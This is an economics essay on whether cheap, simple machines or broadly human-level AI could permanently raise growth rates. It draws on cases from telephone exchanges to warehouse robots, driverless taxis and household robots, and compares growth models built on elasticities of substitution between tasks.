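Roboticists call the space that a robot can reach its envelope. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses "enveloping" to mean fitting the world around a machine's limited abilities. A dishwasher, for example, sprays hot water inside a sealed box with racks that hold everything in a suitable position, so it doesn't need to recognise plates. Floridi (2011) argues in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* that people have been enveloping the world for decades without fully realising it, while attempts to build real intelligence failed.

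Changing the product is sometimes easier than building a robot to handle it. Threading and tying shoelaces takes few steps but a lot of dexterity, which makes it hard for robots. In 2016 Nike began selling a shoe that tightens itself with a small motor and a cable, which removes the need for a robot that ties laces.

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor calls the same strategy environmental control. Robots can install windscreens on new cars because each car arrives in the same place and position. When a windscreen breaks, a technician replaces it, because every damaged car is a little different. Autor connects this to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. A programmer can't write rules for a skill that nobody can put into words. One way around this is to change the surroundings until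 a few simple rules are enough. The other is to build machines that infer the unspoken rules from human examples.

People will change their surroundings a great deal to suit a machine if the reward is large enough. Cars can't cross forests or bogs, so Americans have covered an area about the size of Ohio with roads, car parks and other hard surfaces. But the awkward part of a job often falls at the edge of the environment built for the machine. With a dishwasher, someone still has to clear the table, scrape the plates, load the machine and put everything away.

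#### The telephone exchange

The telephone exchange is probably the best historical case for simple machines. In 1910 a caller told an operator a name or number, and the operator plugged a cable into the right socket. No machine of the time could understand speech. Automatic exchanges avoided the problem by giving every line a number that callers could dial themselves.

In one common design, dialling 4 sends four electrical pulses, each of which lifts a metal arm by one row of contacts. Dialling 7 then turns the arm seven contacts along that row, where it touches the wires for line 47. Longer numbers use several switches in a chain. Each switch is a finite-state machine whose state is the position of its arm.

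Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T converted more than half of the American telephone network to mechanical switching. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that converted at different times. After a city converted, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50 to 80%. Later groups of young women were still about as likely to have a job, because secretarial and service work grew. But ten years later, the operators who had lost their jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not working at all.

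Telephone operator was a common job, and automatic switches, which had no intelligence, eliminated most of it. The switches handled only local calls at first, and operators went on connecting long-distance calls for decades. There is no sign that the change caused a lasting jump in the economy's growth rate.

Automating the switching of calls also took a long time. Inventors had working mechanical switches by the early 1890s, but AT&T didn't replace its last manual exchange until 1978. In a second study, Feigenbaum and Gross found that switching was connected to almost every other part of AT&T's business, so the company had to adapt its system and the machines to each other before it could begin automating. Even then, the machines at first paid for themselves only in large markets. Callers also took over part of the operator's job, because they now had to look up and dial numbers themselves.

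#### The warehouse

In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a company whose squat robots carry shelves around a warehouse. The robots worked on a flat floor with coded stickers that told them where they were, in an area closed to people. A central program decided which shelf each robot should fetch. In a typical Kiva warehouse, the work went like this:

1. Robots line up empty shelves, and people put goods on them.
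2. The robots take the shelves into storage.
3. When an order arrives, a robot brings the right shelf to a worker.
4. A laser pointer shows the worker which object to take.
5. The worker packs it and puts on a label, and the robot takes the shelf away.

The robots only move shelves across a level floor. The worker recognises and grips a toothbrush, a bag of flour or a lampshade, which is much harder for a machine.

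In July 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, across more than 300 sites. It employed about one and a half million people then, up from fewer than 90,000 at the end of 2012. For most of that period the robots seem to have complemented workers, by helping to make fast delivery cheap enough for the business to grow. This fits Autor's complaint that commentators overstate how much machines replace workers and ignore how they complement them.

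That may be changing. In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team hoped to avoid more than 600,000 US hires by 2033, even if the company sold twice as many products. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans. To automate more of the work, Amazon is relying on more capable robots rather than simpler ones. Its Vulcan robot, introduced in 2025, uses cameras, a sense of touch and learned models to handle about three-quarters of the types of items in Amazon's warehouses. If robots do replace the people who pick goods off shelves, it will be because engineers made the robots more capable, after decades of rearranging the warehouse failed to remove the need for human pickers.

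### Making up for weakness with numbers

Brooks and Flynn wanted to replace the single, hand-built planetary rover with a swarm of mass-produced ones weighing one or two kilograms each. This would reduce construction costs and launch weight. The rovers would control themselves, so they would need less communications equipment and no team on Earth to steer them. Simpler robots are also quicker to develop. The walking robot Genghis took 12 weeks, with two people doing most of the work.

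The main attraction is that the mission can succeed even if most of the robots fail. Suppose each of n robots has an independent probability p of finding what the mission is looking for. The chance that at least one finds it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Twenty robots that each have only a 20% chance of success have a 98.8% chance between them, which might well beat one expensive rover.

The formula holds only if the robots fail independently and a single success is enough, as in searching for a mineral. If all twenty have a wheel that jams in fine dust, they are not much better than one. On a production line, every step must succeed. If 20 machines each do their step correctly 95% of the time, only about 36% of products get through without a fault. Spare machines can help, but the line then needs a way to detect faults and send the work to another machine.

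Brooks had similar ambitions for Earth. Kevin Kelly, writing in the 1990s about Brooks's laboratory, described a plan to flood the world with small, cheap, "semi-thinking things". For about ten dollars extra, a door could contain a chip that detects people leaving and signals the lights. A tiny robot could live in the corner of a television screen and clean off the dust when nobody was watching. Like insects, these machines would outnumber people, who would hardly notice them.

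Much of this has happened, though mostly without the robots. Manufacturers now ship tens of billions of microcontrollers a year, and these tiny computers run toothbrushes, lifts, thermostats and car windows. Factories use an industrial version, the programmable logic controller. It reads its sensors, applies a list of fixed rules, switches motors and valves on or off, and repeats this many times a second. One rule might be to open a valve if a bottle is in place and the guard is closed.

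In an interview with the economics website Econlib (2018), Brooks said that every factory uses these controllers. They date from the late 1960s, and technicians still program them as if wiring the relays they replaced. The largest manufacturer told him that it aimed to upgrade its software three times every 20 years. Companies replace factory equipment slowly, which is one reason to doubt that even a very cheap machine would transform an economy within a few years.

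These controllers are close to being insect-like machines, and people have used them in huge numbers for half a century. In that time, output per worker in the rich countries has mostly grown more slowly than in the decades before. Growth might have been slower still without the controllers, and they have surely made many products cheaper. But this record is fairly strong evidence that adding more machines of this kind does not, by itself, cause a lasting jump in the growth rate.

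### Traders who choose at random

A swarm of simple machines needs some way to divide up the work. Ants use pheromones to do this, and people often use prices. Kelly reports that some observers noticed a similarity between markets and Brooks's robots. A farmer can respond to a rise in the price of eggs without knowing the reason for it, just as the robot Herbert's hand can respond to a can between its fingers without information about how it got there.

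In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how little intelligence a market needs. They set up an auction in which buyers and sellers could make offers at any time, and a deal took place whenever a bid met an asking price. Each buyer had a fixed value for a unit of an imaginary good, and each seller had a fixed cost. They measured efficiency as the total gain from the trades divided by the largest possible gain.

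Some of the traders were business students. Others were programs that chose their offers at random, with no memory and no strategy. One set of programs could offer anything from 1 to 200. The other set was also barred from trading at a loss. In five markets, the programs that could trade at a loss achieved about 49% to 90% of the possible gains. The programs with the no-loss rule achieved 97% or more, about the same as the students.

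A small example helps explain the result. Suppose two buyers value the good at 100 and 40, and two sellers have costs of 30 and 90. The best outcome is a single trade between the buyer at 100 and the seller at 30, for a total gain of 70. If everyone trades, the total gain is only 20.

Random pairs now keep making new offers until a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer bids anything from zero to its value, and each seller asks for anything from its cost to 200. The seller at 90 usually asks for more than 100, so it rarely gets a deal, and the buyer at 40 rarely bids enough. The first trade is therefore the best one about 92% of the time, and the average efficiency is about 95%. The traders with the most to gain are the most likely to make a deal, so nobody has to look for the best trade.

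Later work found that this depends a lot on the rules of the market:

- Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that random traders' average prices come close to the standard economic prediction only when supply and demand have suitable shapes. In other markets, the traders needed at least a simple way to learn from previous offers.
- Marco LiCalzi and Paolo Pellizzari examined a less obvious feature of the experiment. After each trade, the auction cancelled all remaining offers and everyone started again. When they removed this reset, the no-loss rule was no longer enough to produce an efficient market, and learning helped a great deal.
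- Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat argued that refusing to trade at a loss is already a form of rationality, so the market was not doing all the work.

The last objection is fair, but it only slightly weakens the case for simple machines, because a machine could follow the no-loss rule with a single comparison. A bigger problem is that the researchers told each trader exactly what the good was worth. In a real economy, somebody has to find out whether customers would want a folding bicycle, or whether a supplier's cheap steel will crack. The experiment shows that very simple traders can allocate existing goods well if somebody designs a good auction and supplies the values. It doesn't show who would design the auctions and work out the values in an economy of simple machines.

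### Telling ants what to do

The researcher Katja Grace (2023) thinks real ants could do a lot of useful work for us, such as cleaning inside pipes, looking for leaks behind walls or carrying glue into small cracks. She is responding to an argument people sometimes make, that a very advanced AI would not bother to trade with us because we don't trade with ants. She thinks the reason we don't trade with ants is not that they have nothing useful to offer.

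Grace also roughly estimates the price of having ants clean. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. She allows $5, since the ants might want more than they now get from foraging. One colony might take three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass, or about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor weigh less than 50 grams, so the colony could clean it for about $5 a day, compared with around $35 an hour for a human cleaner.

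Her numbers are guesses, and most customers would object to a million ants in a cafeteria. But even if the numbers are off by a factor of five, the ants would still be cheap. The reason we don't hire them is that we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay them for it. They may also lack the concepts and memory to keep an agreement for five minutes.

Farmers have used ants to control pests since about AD 400, according to Grace. Chinese citrus growers put ants' nests in their trees and laid bamboo strips between the branches, so that the ants could walk from tree to tree and attack insects. The growers didn't need to explain anything, because the ants already attacked insects and the bamboo helped them do it in the right place. This is enveloping, and it works only for jobs close to what the ants would do anyway.

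Robots are easier to direct than ants because people can program them. But if a machine can't understand a request, somebody has to turn each new job into rules, as the designers of the termite-inspired building robots did with a separate planning program. That is little work if a million robots do the same job for ten years, but much more if each customer wants something different every afternoon. A system that understands ordinary language could turn requests into rules and let the machines doing the physical work stay simple, but the economy would then depend on at least one kind of machine that was far from insect-like.

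### Machines that build machines

Living things are the strongest reason to think that fast growth doesn't require intelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about how AI might accelerate technology and industry, reports that in ideal conditions fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week and duckweed, a small floating plant, in less than two days. One species of bacterium takes under ten minutes. World output has recently grown at roughly 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years, compared with the 15 years in Hanson's 2008 article.

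The paper also gives the example of automated factories that can each build another in two years. If three-quarters of them build factories while the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years, doubling about every two and a half years. If such factories came to make up most of the economy, they would cause a lasting jump in the growth rate, with output doubling about nine times as fast as it does today.

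Another calculation starts from a $100,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year. Because a robot can work nearly all the time, the calculation counts its work as five times the worker's, or $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity, maintenance and other costs, the robot pays for itself in less than six months. If its owner spent all the profit on more robots, their number could double about twice a year.

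But these robots and factories are not simple machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that human-level AI and dextrous robots can replace almost all skilled labour. It argues that no such explosion has happened yet because machines have always needed people to work beside them, so adding machines without adding people eventually stops being worthwhile. The biological examples are therefore better evidence for simple machines, since a bacterium has no brain.

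Even so, we should ask who designs, repairs and redirects the machines:

- **Design:** Evolution spent billions of years on the bacterium. An engineer could do it faster, but only by using intelligence, which the machines would need to borrow from people or from a more capable AI. Once a good design exists, copying it takes much less thought.
- **Repair:** A swarm of flies doesn't repair a damaged fly, because there are plenty of others. A factory could do something similar by throwing away whole modules on a schedule. That doesn't help when a bad batch of steel ruins every module, and somebody has to work out why.
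- **Redirection:** Duckweed only makes more duckweed. Once it covers the pond, nobody wants any more of it. Modern economies grew rich largely by making new things, such as antibiotics and telephones, rather than thousands of times as much of what people had in 1800.

Flies and bacteria also find most of their ingredients ready-made, while a machine that copies itself needs refined metal and manufactured motors. The RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer and his colleagues designed to copy itself, shows how far machines are from making everything they need. In 2008 it could print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People had to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the machine. Even if a factory could make 95% of its own parts, the supply of the other 5% would have to double as quickly as the number of factories.

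Robots already build robots. FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer, has used them for this since the early 2000s, and parts of its factory can reportedly run unsupervised for up to 30 days. But engineers design the robots, other companies supply many of the parts, and FANUC builds only as many as customers order.

Perhaps the most plausible version combines simple and complex machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that humanoid robots will be popular at first, but argues that building special-purpose robots and adapting everything else to them would be more efficient in the long run. Most of the robot workers in a fast-growing economy could then be quite simple. But if continually redesigning them and their surroundings requires human-level AI, the economy's growth would still depend on it.

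### What industrial robots have done so far

Industrial robots are a useful test because many of them repeat a fixed movement inside a factory arranged for them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million at work at the end of 2024, about 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed 542,000 that year, more than half of them in China. At 9% a year, the number of robots doubles about every eight years. It is growing much faster than the human population but far more slowly than duckweed or the imagined factories.

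Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated how robots affected American workers between 1990 and 2007. Local booms and slumps affect both robot use and jobs, so simply comparing places with more and fewer robots could mislead. Instead, they predicted each area's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. An area with many car factories, for example, was much more exposed than one with many hospitals.

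"Robots and Jobs" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of Americans in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That is about 3.3 fewer jobs for each robot. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so the total loss was about 400,000 jobs. This is a serious loss for the towns involved, but small in a country with well over a hundred million workers.

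Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found larger benefits. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour worked, and did not significantly reduce total employment. That is a lot for a single technology, but it would take about 190 years to double output per hour on its own, so it is not a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

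Five billion robots might transform the economy even if five million are too few, as a supporter of the simple-machine view could argue. But car makers have been buying robots for decades, and factories were the easiest places to rearrange for them. Most of the next billion robots would have to work in places that are harder to adapt.

### Roads and homes

Roads are a good test of how far enveloping can go, because they are already highly artificial. In 1997 eight Buicks drove themselves in a close line along a motorway near San Diego, following magnets in the road surface. The system worked, but using it everywhere would have required magnets in every road, and a car can't use magnets to detect a child who has run out between two parked cars.

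Floridi wrote in 2011 that driverless vehicles were improving because their surroundings suited them better, not because they had become intelligent. Brooks similarly told Econlib in 2018 that driverless cars would begin in special areas with their own traffic laws, and that cities would gradually change around them, rather than the cars simply replacing ordinary ones. He mentioned a much-publicised driverless taxi in Tokyo that made four round trips a day on the same route, with a person in the driver's seat just in case.

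So far, this looks mostly wrong. By February 2026 Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, was providing more than 400,000 rides a week on ordinary American streets, among human drivers and pedestrians. Its cars use large neural networks to interpret sensor data and predict what other road users will do.

Waymo's cars still have a kind of envelope. The company maps an area in detail before it begins service, and its staff can help a car remotely. In December 2025, a power cut turned off many of San Francisco's traffic lights. The cars could treat an unlit signal as a stop sign, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that the staff couldn't keep up, and some cars stopped and blocked the street. Even so, most of the progress came from making the cars better at handling the city.

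Changing a city to suit machines is also politically difficult. Floridi warned that people might have to adjust to their machines because the machines would not work otherwise. People might accept a motorway lane fenced off for robots, but few parents would accept a fence between their house and the playground.

Household robots have moved in the same direction. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which launched the Roomba in 2002. The early models cleaned a room by spiralling, following walls and turning when they bumped into something. In 2015 the company added a camera and a map so that the robot could clean in rows and return to where it had stopped. In 2021 it introduced a model trained to recognise cables and pet mess. The robot still had a bump sensor, but reflexes alone had handled pet mess poorly.

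Laundry is an even clearer case. In 2019 Floridi expected box-shaped machines similar to dishwashers, rather than humanoid robots, to iron and fold clothes. One of his examples was FoldiMate, a folding machine whose owner had to clip on each garment by hand. Its maker closed in 2021. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated robot arms that took crumpled clothes out of a dryer and folded them, using a large model trained on many tasks. The model's 2025 successor could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it made many mistakes.

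These robots are not yet good enough to replace many workers, and a cheap folding machine might still succeed. But engineers, who had good reason to prefer simple designs, ended up using complex ones in cluttered places that they could not rearrange.

RethinkX suggests that a person could operate the robot remotely until its software improves. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot that a member of staff can operate remotely for tasks it can't do itself. A remote operator could live in a country with lower wages, which would matter a great deal to cleaners in expensive cities. But if an hour's cleaning takes the operator an hour, the robot only moves the work to another person.

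## The case that only broadly human-level machines would bring the shift

A company whose household robots need full-time remote operators can't clean more homes just by buying more robots. Some economists expect that even if machines take over most tasks in an economy, the tasks that still need people will similarly limit total output. On this view, growth can't jump to a much higher rate until machines can do nearly everything that people do.

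### Hanson's rising sea

In his IEEE Spectrum article, Robin Hanson pictures the tasks in an economy as a landscape beside an ocean, where higher ground means a greater human advantage over machines. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are high up. People and machines are equally good at the tasks along the shore, and machines do the tasks under water. The water rises when machines get cheaper or smarter.

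If tasks are spread evenly by how hard they are for machines, each improvement lets machines take over a few more, and the people who did them move to tasks that machines still can't do. Machines have replaced and helped people in this way for centuries without causing explosive growth. But suppose machines can almost do a huge number of tasks. One more small improvement would then let them do all of those tasks. Hanson expects this situation if the cheapest smart machines are whole brain emulations, because a copy of a human brain should be good and bad at roughly the same things as a human.

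He doubts that a breakthrough in one industry could have the same effect. Farming, mining, energy, transport, communications and construction each make up only a small percentage of a rich economy. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace labour in general would affect almost everything.

Hanson gives three reasons why growth would accelerate once the plateau flooded:

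1. Factories can build a capable machine much faster than parents and schools can raise and educate a worker. He thinks this could easily double or quadruple growth rates.
2. Computing has long become cheaper much faster than the economy has grown. If most workers are computers, the cost of workers falls at that rate too.
3. A faster-growing economy uses more computers and spends more on developing them, so they improve even faster.

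Narrow machines already benefit from all three to some extent. For example, a car maker can get another welding robot in far less than the 18 years it takes to raise a human worker. But once machines do most of the work, their rapid improvement has a large effect on the whole economy.

J. Storrs Hall replied in his essay for the Foresight Institute that the plateau isn't flat, so flooding it would take at least a decade. Hanson's 2001 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, lets us estimate how steep the ground would have to be for him to be right. It ranks jobs by people's advantage over computers and assumes that the advantage is three times as large for the job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as for the job a quarter of the way up. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three-quarters in four years, if computer prices halved every two years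 and output per person grew by 22% a year. With 3% growth, the same equation gives about six years. For the change to take 20 years, the advantage would have to differ between those two jobs by a factor of about 600.

Today's systems suggest that machines' advantage over people varies considerably between tasks. METR's time horizons, for example, are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for its usual tasks. A time horizon isn't the same as a cost advantage, but a gap that large is hard to reconcile with cost advantages that differ only by a factor of three. Hanson's plateau was most plausible for copies of human brains, and today's systems are quite different from those.

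#### How much faster growth could be

Hanson's 2001 paper also estimates how much growth would accelerate. In its simplest version, the economy grows each year by

growth = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, h is population growth, and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights α, β and γ measure how much labour, ordinary capital and computers contribute to output. Hanson sets a at 1% and h at 1.5%, and assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 35%. With weights of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for capital and 0.02 for computers, the economy grows by 4.3% a year. If computers can do all the work that people do, labour's weight of 0.25 is added to that of computers, and growth rises to 45% a year, which doubles output every 18 months.

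But in Hanson's own model, growth accelerates long before machines can do every task. If customers want real people for some services and labour keeps a weight of 0.05, output still doubles every 27 months. If labour keeps half its original weight, the formula gives growth of over 17% a year.

We should also be cautious about his dates. The paper cites Hanson's earlier projection from the history of growth, which gave a median date of around 2025 for output to start doubling every year or two. Output is growing much more slowly than that.

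### How a few human tasks can hold back the rest

The argument that the shift needs nearly complete automation depends on how easily more of one task's output can make up for less of another's, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. In Hanson's model, the elasticity between jobs is 1, so if one job's output grows without limit, total output does too. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce tasks limit total output, however much the others grow. A hospital with unlimited free X-rays still can't repair more broken hips than its surgeons have time for. Surgery is then a bottleneck task, one that machines can't yet do and that limits the gains from automating the tasks around it.

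Suppose an economy has ten workers and ten equally important tasks. Each worker does a different task and produces an output of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output is 1 divided by the average of 1/output across the ten tasks, so it starts at 1.

Now machines make five of the tasks free, so that everyone can have as much of them as they want. One divided by an unlimited amount is zero, so each of these tasks contributes zero. The five displaced workers move to the other five tasks. Each of those now has two workers and an output of 2, so it contributes a half. The average of five zeros and five halves is a quarter, and total output is one divided by that, or 4. If the displaced workers had stayed at home, it would have been 2.

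The same reasoning works for any elasticity s below 1 and any share b of tasks that becomes free. Total output is

Y = [average of y^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

where y is the output of each task. Then:

1. At the start, y is 1 for every task, so Y is 1.
2. The exponent (s−1)/s is negative, so a task with unlimited output adds nothing to the average.
3. The workers spread out over the remaining share of tasks, 1 − b, so each of those tasks has an output of 1/(1 − b).
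4. The average is therefore (1 − b) × [1/(1 − b)]^((s−1)/s), which simplifies to (1 − b)^(1/s).
5. Raising this to the power s/(s−1) gives Y = (1 − b)^(1/(s−1)).

The results depend heavily on the elasticity:

| Share of tasks that become free | Output multiplies by, if s = 0.2 | If s = 0.5 | If s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 4 | 32 |
| 90% | 18 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 316 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

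In every column, most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first half of all tasks multiplies output by 4, but raising the automated share from 90% to 99% multiplies it by a further 100. This is the best reason to think a machine that can do almost everything is worth far more than one that can do most things.

#### A large rise or a lasting jump

Suppose machines take 30 years to make half of all tasks free. A fourfold rise over those 30 years would add 4.7% a year to whatever growth the economy would have had anyway. That would be a huge change, but the extra growth would stop in year 31 if machines didn't take over any more tasks.

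For the extra growth to last, the share of tasks that people do has to keep shrinking. With an elasticity of 0.5, output grows by about 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. For output to grow by 10% a year, machines would have to take over about 4.7% of the remaining tasks each year. After a century at that pace, people would be doing less than 1% of the original tasks. A lasting jump in growth therefore leads to nearly complete automation, even if the jump begins long before that point.

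#### What the formula leaves out

Treating automated tasks as free is an important simplification. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, allow for a limited supply of machines. If an economy's machines have the same total capacity as its workers, full automation only doubles output. With ten times as many machines, full automation multiplies output by 11, and the economy gets all of that gain once machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks. Beyond that point, making machines more versatile doesn't raise output unless there are also more of them.

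The formula also assumes a fixed list of tasks, but people can often redesign work to avoid a bottleneck, as telephone companies did when they had callers dial numbers themselves. If people can usually work around the tasks that machines can't do, the elasticity is higher in the long run than it looks today, and narrow machines can achieve more.

Finally, the formula depends on how many tasks are automated, not on how many machines do them. A thousand narrow systems that together did 99% of tasks would raise output as much as one general machine that did 99%. The case for a general machine depends on what the remaining tasks are like. Many are probably rare or change from week to week, so a separate machine for each would not be worth building.

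People also keep inventing new jobs. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job usually combines old abilities in a new way. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, involves deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that already had all the basic abilities could do a new job as soon as it appeared, whereas engineers would have to redesign or retrain a narrow machine.

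### What the main models assume

#### Growth that stays steady

People have automated a large share of the work done in 1800, but growth hasn't exploded. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain this with an idea from the economist William Baumol. When an industry such as farming becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and its share of the economy often shrinks. Services that improve slowly then take up more of people's spending, so they have more influence on the overall growth rate. Growth may therefore depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" rather than on what machines already do well.

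This is the bottleneck argument applied to whole industries. It also explains why automation hasn't eliminated labour's share of income. According to an IESE Insight summary of the research, machines can take over many jobs without changing that share, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable.

Coey (2025) warns against concluding from this that AI won't matter much. AI could radically transform many industries and greatly raise living standards while overall growth stays slow. If machines made medical diagnosis and legal advice almost free, people would be much better off, even if a shortage of builders kept the growth rate low. The point about welfare is a good one, but it doesn't support the claim that narrow machines would cause a lasting jump in growth.

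#### Acemoglu's small number

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined, by at most 0.66% over ten years. The paper multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. MIT Sloan reports that Acemoglu expected firms to use AI profitably for only about 5% of tasks in that time, which implies an average saving of about 13%. By comparison, Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would raise world output by 7% in a decade.

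MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his estimate that AI will raise total output by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. American output has grown by about 3% a year on average since 1947, so ten years of gains from AI would equal about six months of ordinary growth.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that many other academic economists expect much larger effects. The method is reasonable for small changes, but its result depends on two numbers that Acemoglu took from studies of early language models. If machines could instead halve the cost of 40% of tasks, the same multiplication would give a 20% rise in productivity, about 30 times his figure. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research.

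Acemoglu thought his estimate might be too high because the early studies covered tasks that were easy to learn and check. That is still a fair worry for work that is harder to learn and check. But his estimate covers a decade in which limited machines do a small share of tasks. It gives little reason to think machines able to do most tasks would have a small effect.

#### When the last task goes

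Korinek and Suh compare a world in which some tasks always remain too complex for machines with one in which human tasks have a maximum complexity that machines eventually reach. In their simulations, which set the elasticity at 0.5, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise more or less forever if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. If machines can do everything after 20 years, the economy ends up growing by 18% a year.

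The shift happens because machines no longer need people to work beside them. Each new machine then adds as much to output as the one before, so the owners can keep reinvesting the proceeds in more machines.

Wages behave very differently from output. They can be very high while a few tasks still need people, because those tasks are scarce. Once machines can do the last of these tasks, a worker can earn no more than it would cost to use a machine in her place. In the simulation, wages collapse even earlier, because machines take over tasks faster than the economy can build enough machines to keep labour scarce.

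In another scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks and then progress slows. Wages collapse at first but start to recover after about nine years, once there are enough machines to make human labour scarce again. A sudden wave of automation can therefore look to workers like the arrival of human-level AI for several years, even if machines never learn to do everything.

Restrepo's 2025 paper "We Won't Be Missed" separates bottleneck work, which growth can't continue without, from supplementary work, which people value but growth doesn't depend on. If machines can in principle do everything, a growing supply of computing power eventually automates all the bottleneck work, and output then grows along with computing power. People might still perform in theatres or lead religious services. Their wages would depend on the cost of the computing power that could replace them, and labour's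 share of total income would shrink towards zero.

Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic about keeping jobs for people. They consider a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth, and find that this eventually costs the economy almost all of the output it could have had. Their result differs because every task that stays human is a bottleneck in their model. Which model is more realistic depends on the job. A rule that only humans may act in plays would hardly slow down a steelworks, but a rule that a human must approve every contract might slow down the whole economy.

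#### Physical limits

Even a machine that could do all mental work might not be enough to transform the economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people can do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work they can't. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, though both take a lot of thought. Kording and Marinescu argue that each sector needs the other. A better recipe improves a meal, but somebody still has to cook it, and beyond some point improving the recipe further makes no difference.

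They set the elasticity between the two sectors at 0.6, a typical estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing, because nobody has measured it directly. If machines do all the intelligence work and keep getting more powerful while the physical sector stays fixed, output rises and then levels off. In their main example, wages rise at first as automation proceeds, then fall because displaced office workers crowd into physical jobs.

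The ceiling may be quite high, however. Kording and Marinescu tentatively suggest that computers had automated about 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018. With that figure and their other baseline numbers, their formula implies that output can eventually rise roughly sixfold. This is only a rough guide, because they chose some of the numbers for illustration. Still, a model with a firm physical limit can allow a very large one-off rise.

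The more doubtful assumption is that the physical sector stays fixed. They point out that the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, while the price of using AI for a given task has recently halved about every six months. That is a good reason to expect physical work to lag for a while, but not forever, since the machines could help design better robots and factories.

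Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, assumes the opposite, that robots will be able to do any physical work soon after AGI arrives. On that assumption, people or machines can make more of every input, and growth has no fixed bottleneck. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also assume there will be enough energy and equipment. They expect full automation to let output growth rise towards the growth rate of computing power, which they put at 20% to 30% a year.

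Land, minerals and energy could still limit growth. Growth in Korinek and Suh's model eventually stops when they add a fixed resource that accounts for 10% of the economy, because each new machine has less of it to work with. This happens whether or not the machines are intelligent. Machines with general intelligence might find substitutes for a scarce metal, but they can't produce unlimited land.

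#### Checking the machines

Some bottlenecks appear only after machines start doing the work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the scarce input will be people's ability to check what machines have done. A customer can judge a picture or a short piece of code in seconds, which may be why such uses spread first. Checking an engineering project that would take people a year is much slower, even though a machine may finish the project in a week.

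If checking made up 10% of the original work and humans had to keep doing it, output could rise by at most a factor of 100, according to the formula above with an elasticity of 0.5. That would still be a large gain, but the cap would be much lower if complicated machine work needed much more checking than human work does.

Firms could use other machines to do the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that those machines might miss the same errors, and that competition could push firms to skip the checks. Measured output would then grow quickly while hidden mistakes accumulated. Reliability therefore matters more than an average test score, since a machine that is right 99% of the time may still need someone to look for the 1% it gets wrong.

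#### The models side by side

| Model | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Jobs substitute fairly well (elasticity of 1), and computers keep getting cheaper | 45% growth a year with full automation, and much faster growth well before it |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | Essential tasks that are hard to improve limit growth | Automation can continue for a long time without a jump |
| Acemoglu | AI affects few tasks, saves modest amounts and doesn't speed up research | Productivity rises by at most 0.66% in ten years |
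| Korinek and Suh | Tasks substitute poorly (elasticity of 0.5) | About 2% growth a year with gradual automation, and 18% after full automation |
| Restrepo | Machines can do all work, but growth depends on only some of it | Growth follows computing power, even if people keep some jobs |
| Kording and Marinescu | Mental work needs physical work, which expands slowly | Output rises and then levels off |

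Most of these results are compatible. Acemoglu's small number and Korinek and Suh's 18% apply to different machines. But Hanson and the others do disagree about whether growth can jump permanently while people still do a substantial share of the work, and the answer depends mostly on the elasticity.

### Machines that do research

Growth might also jump before machines can do everything if they speed up the research that improves them. Growiec and Prettner think models of gradual automation stop being a good guide at that point, because better technology raises output, which pays for more machines to do research that improves the technology further.

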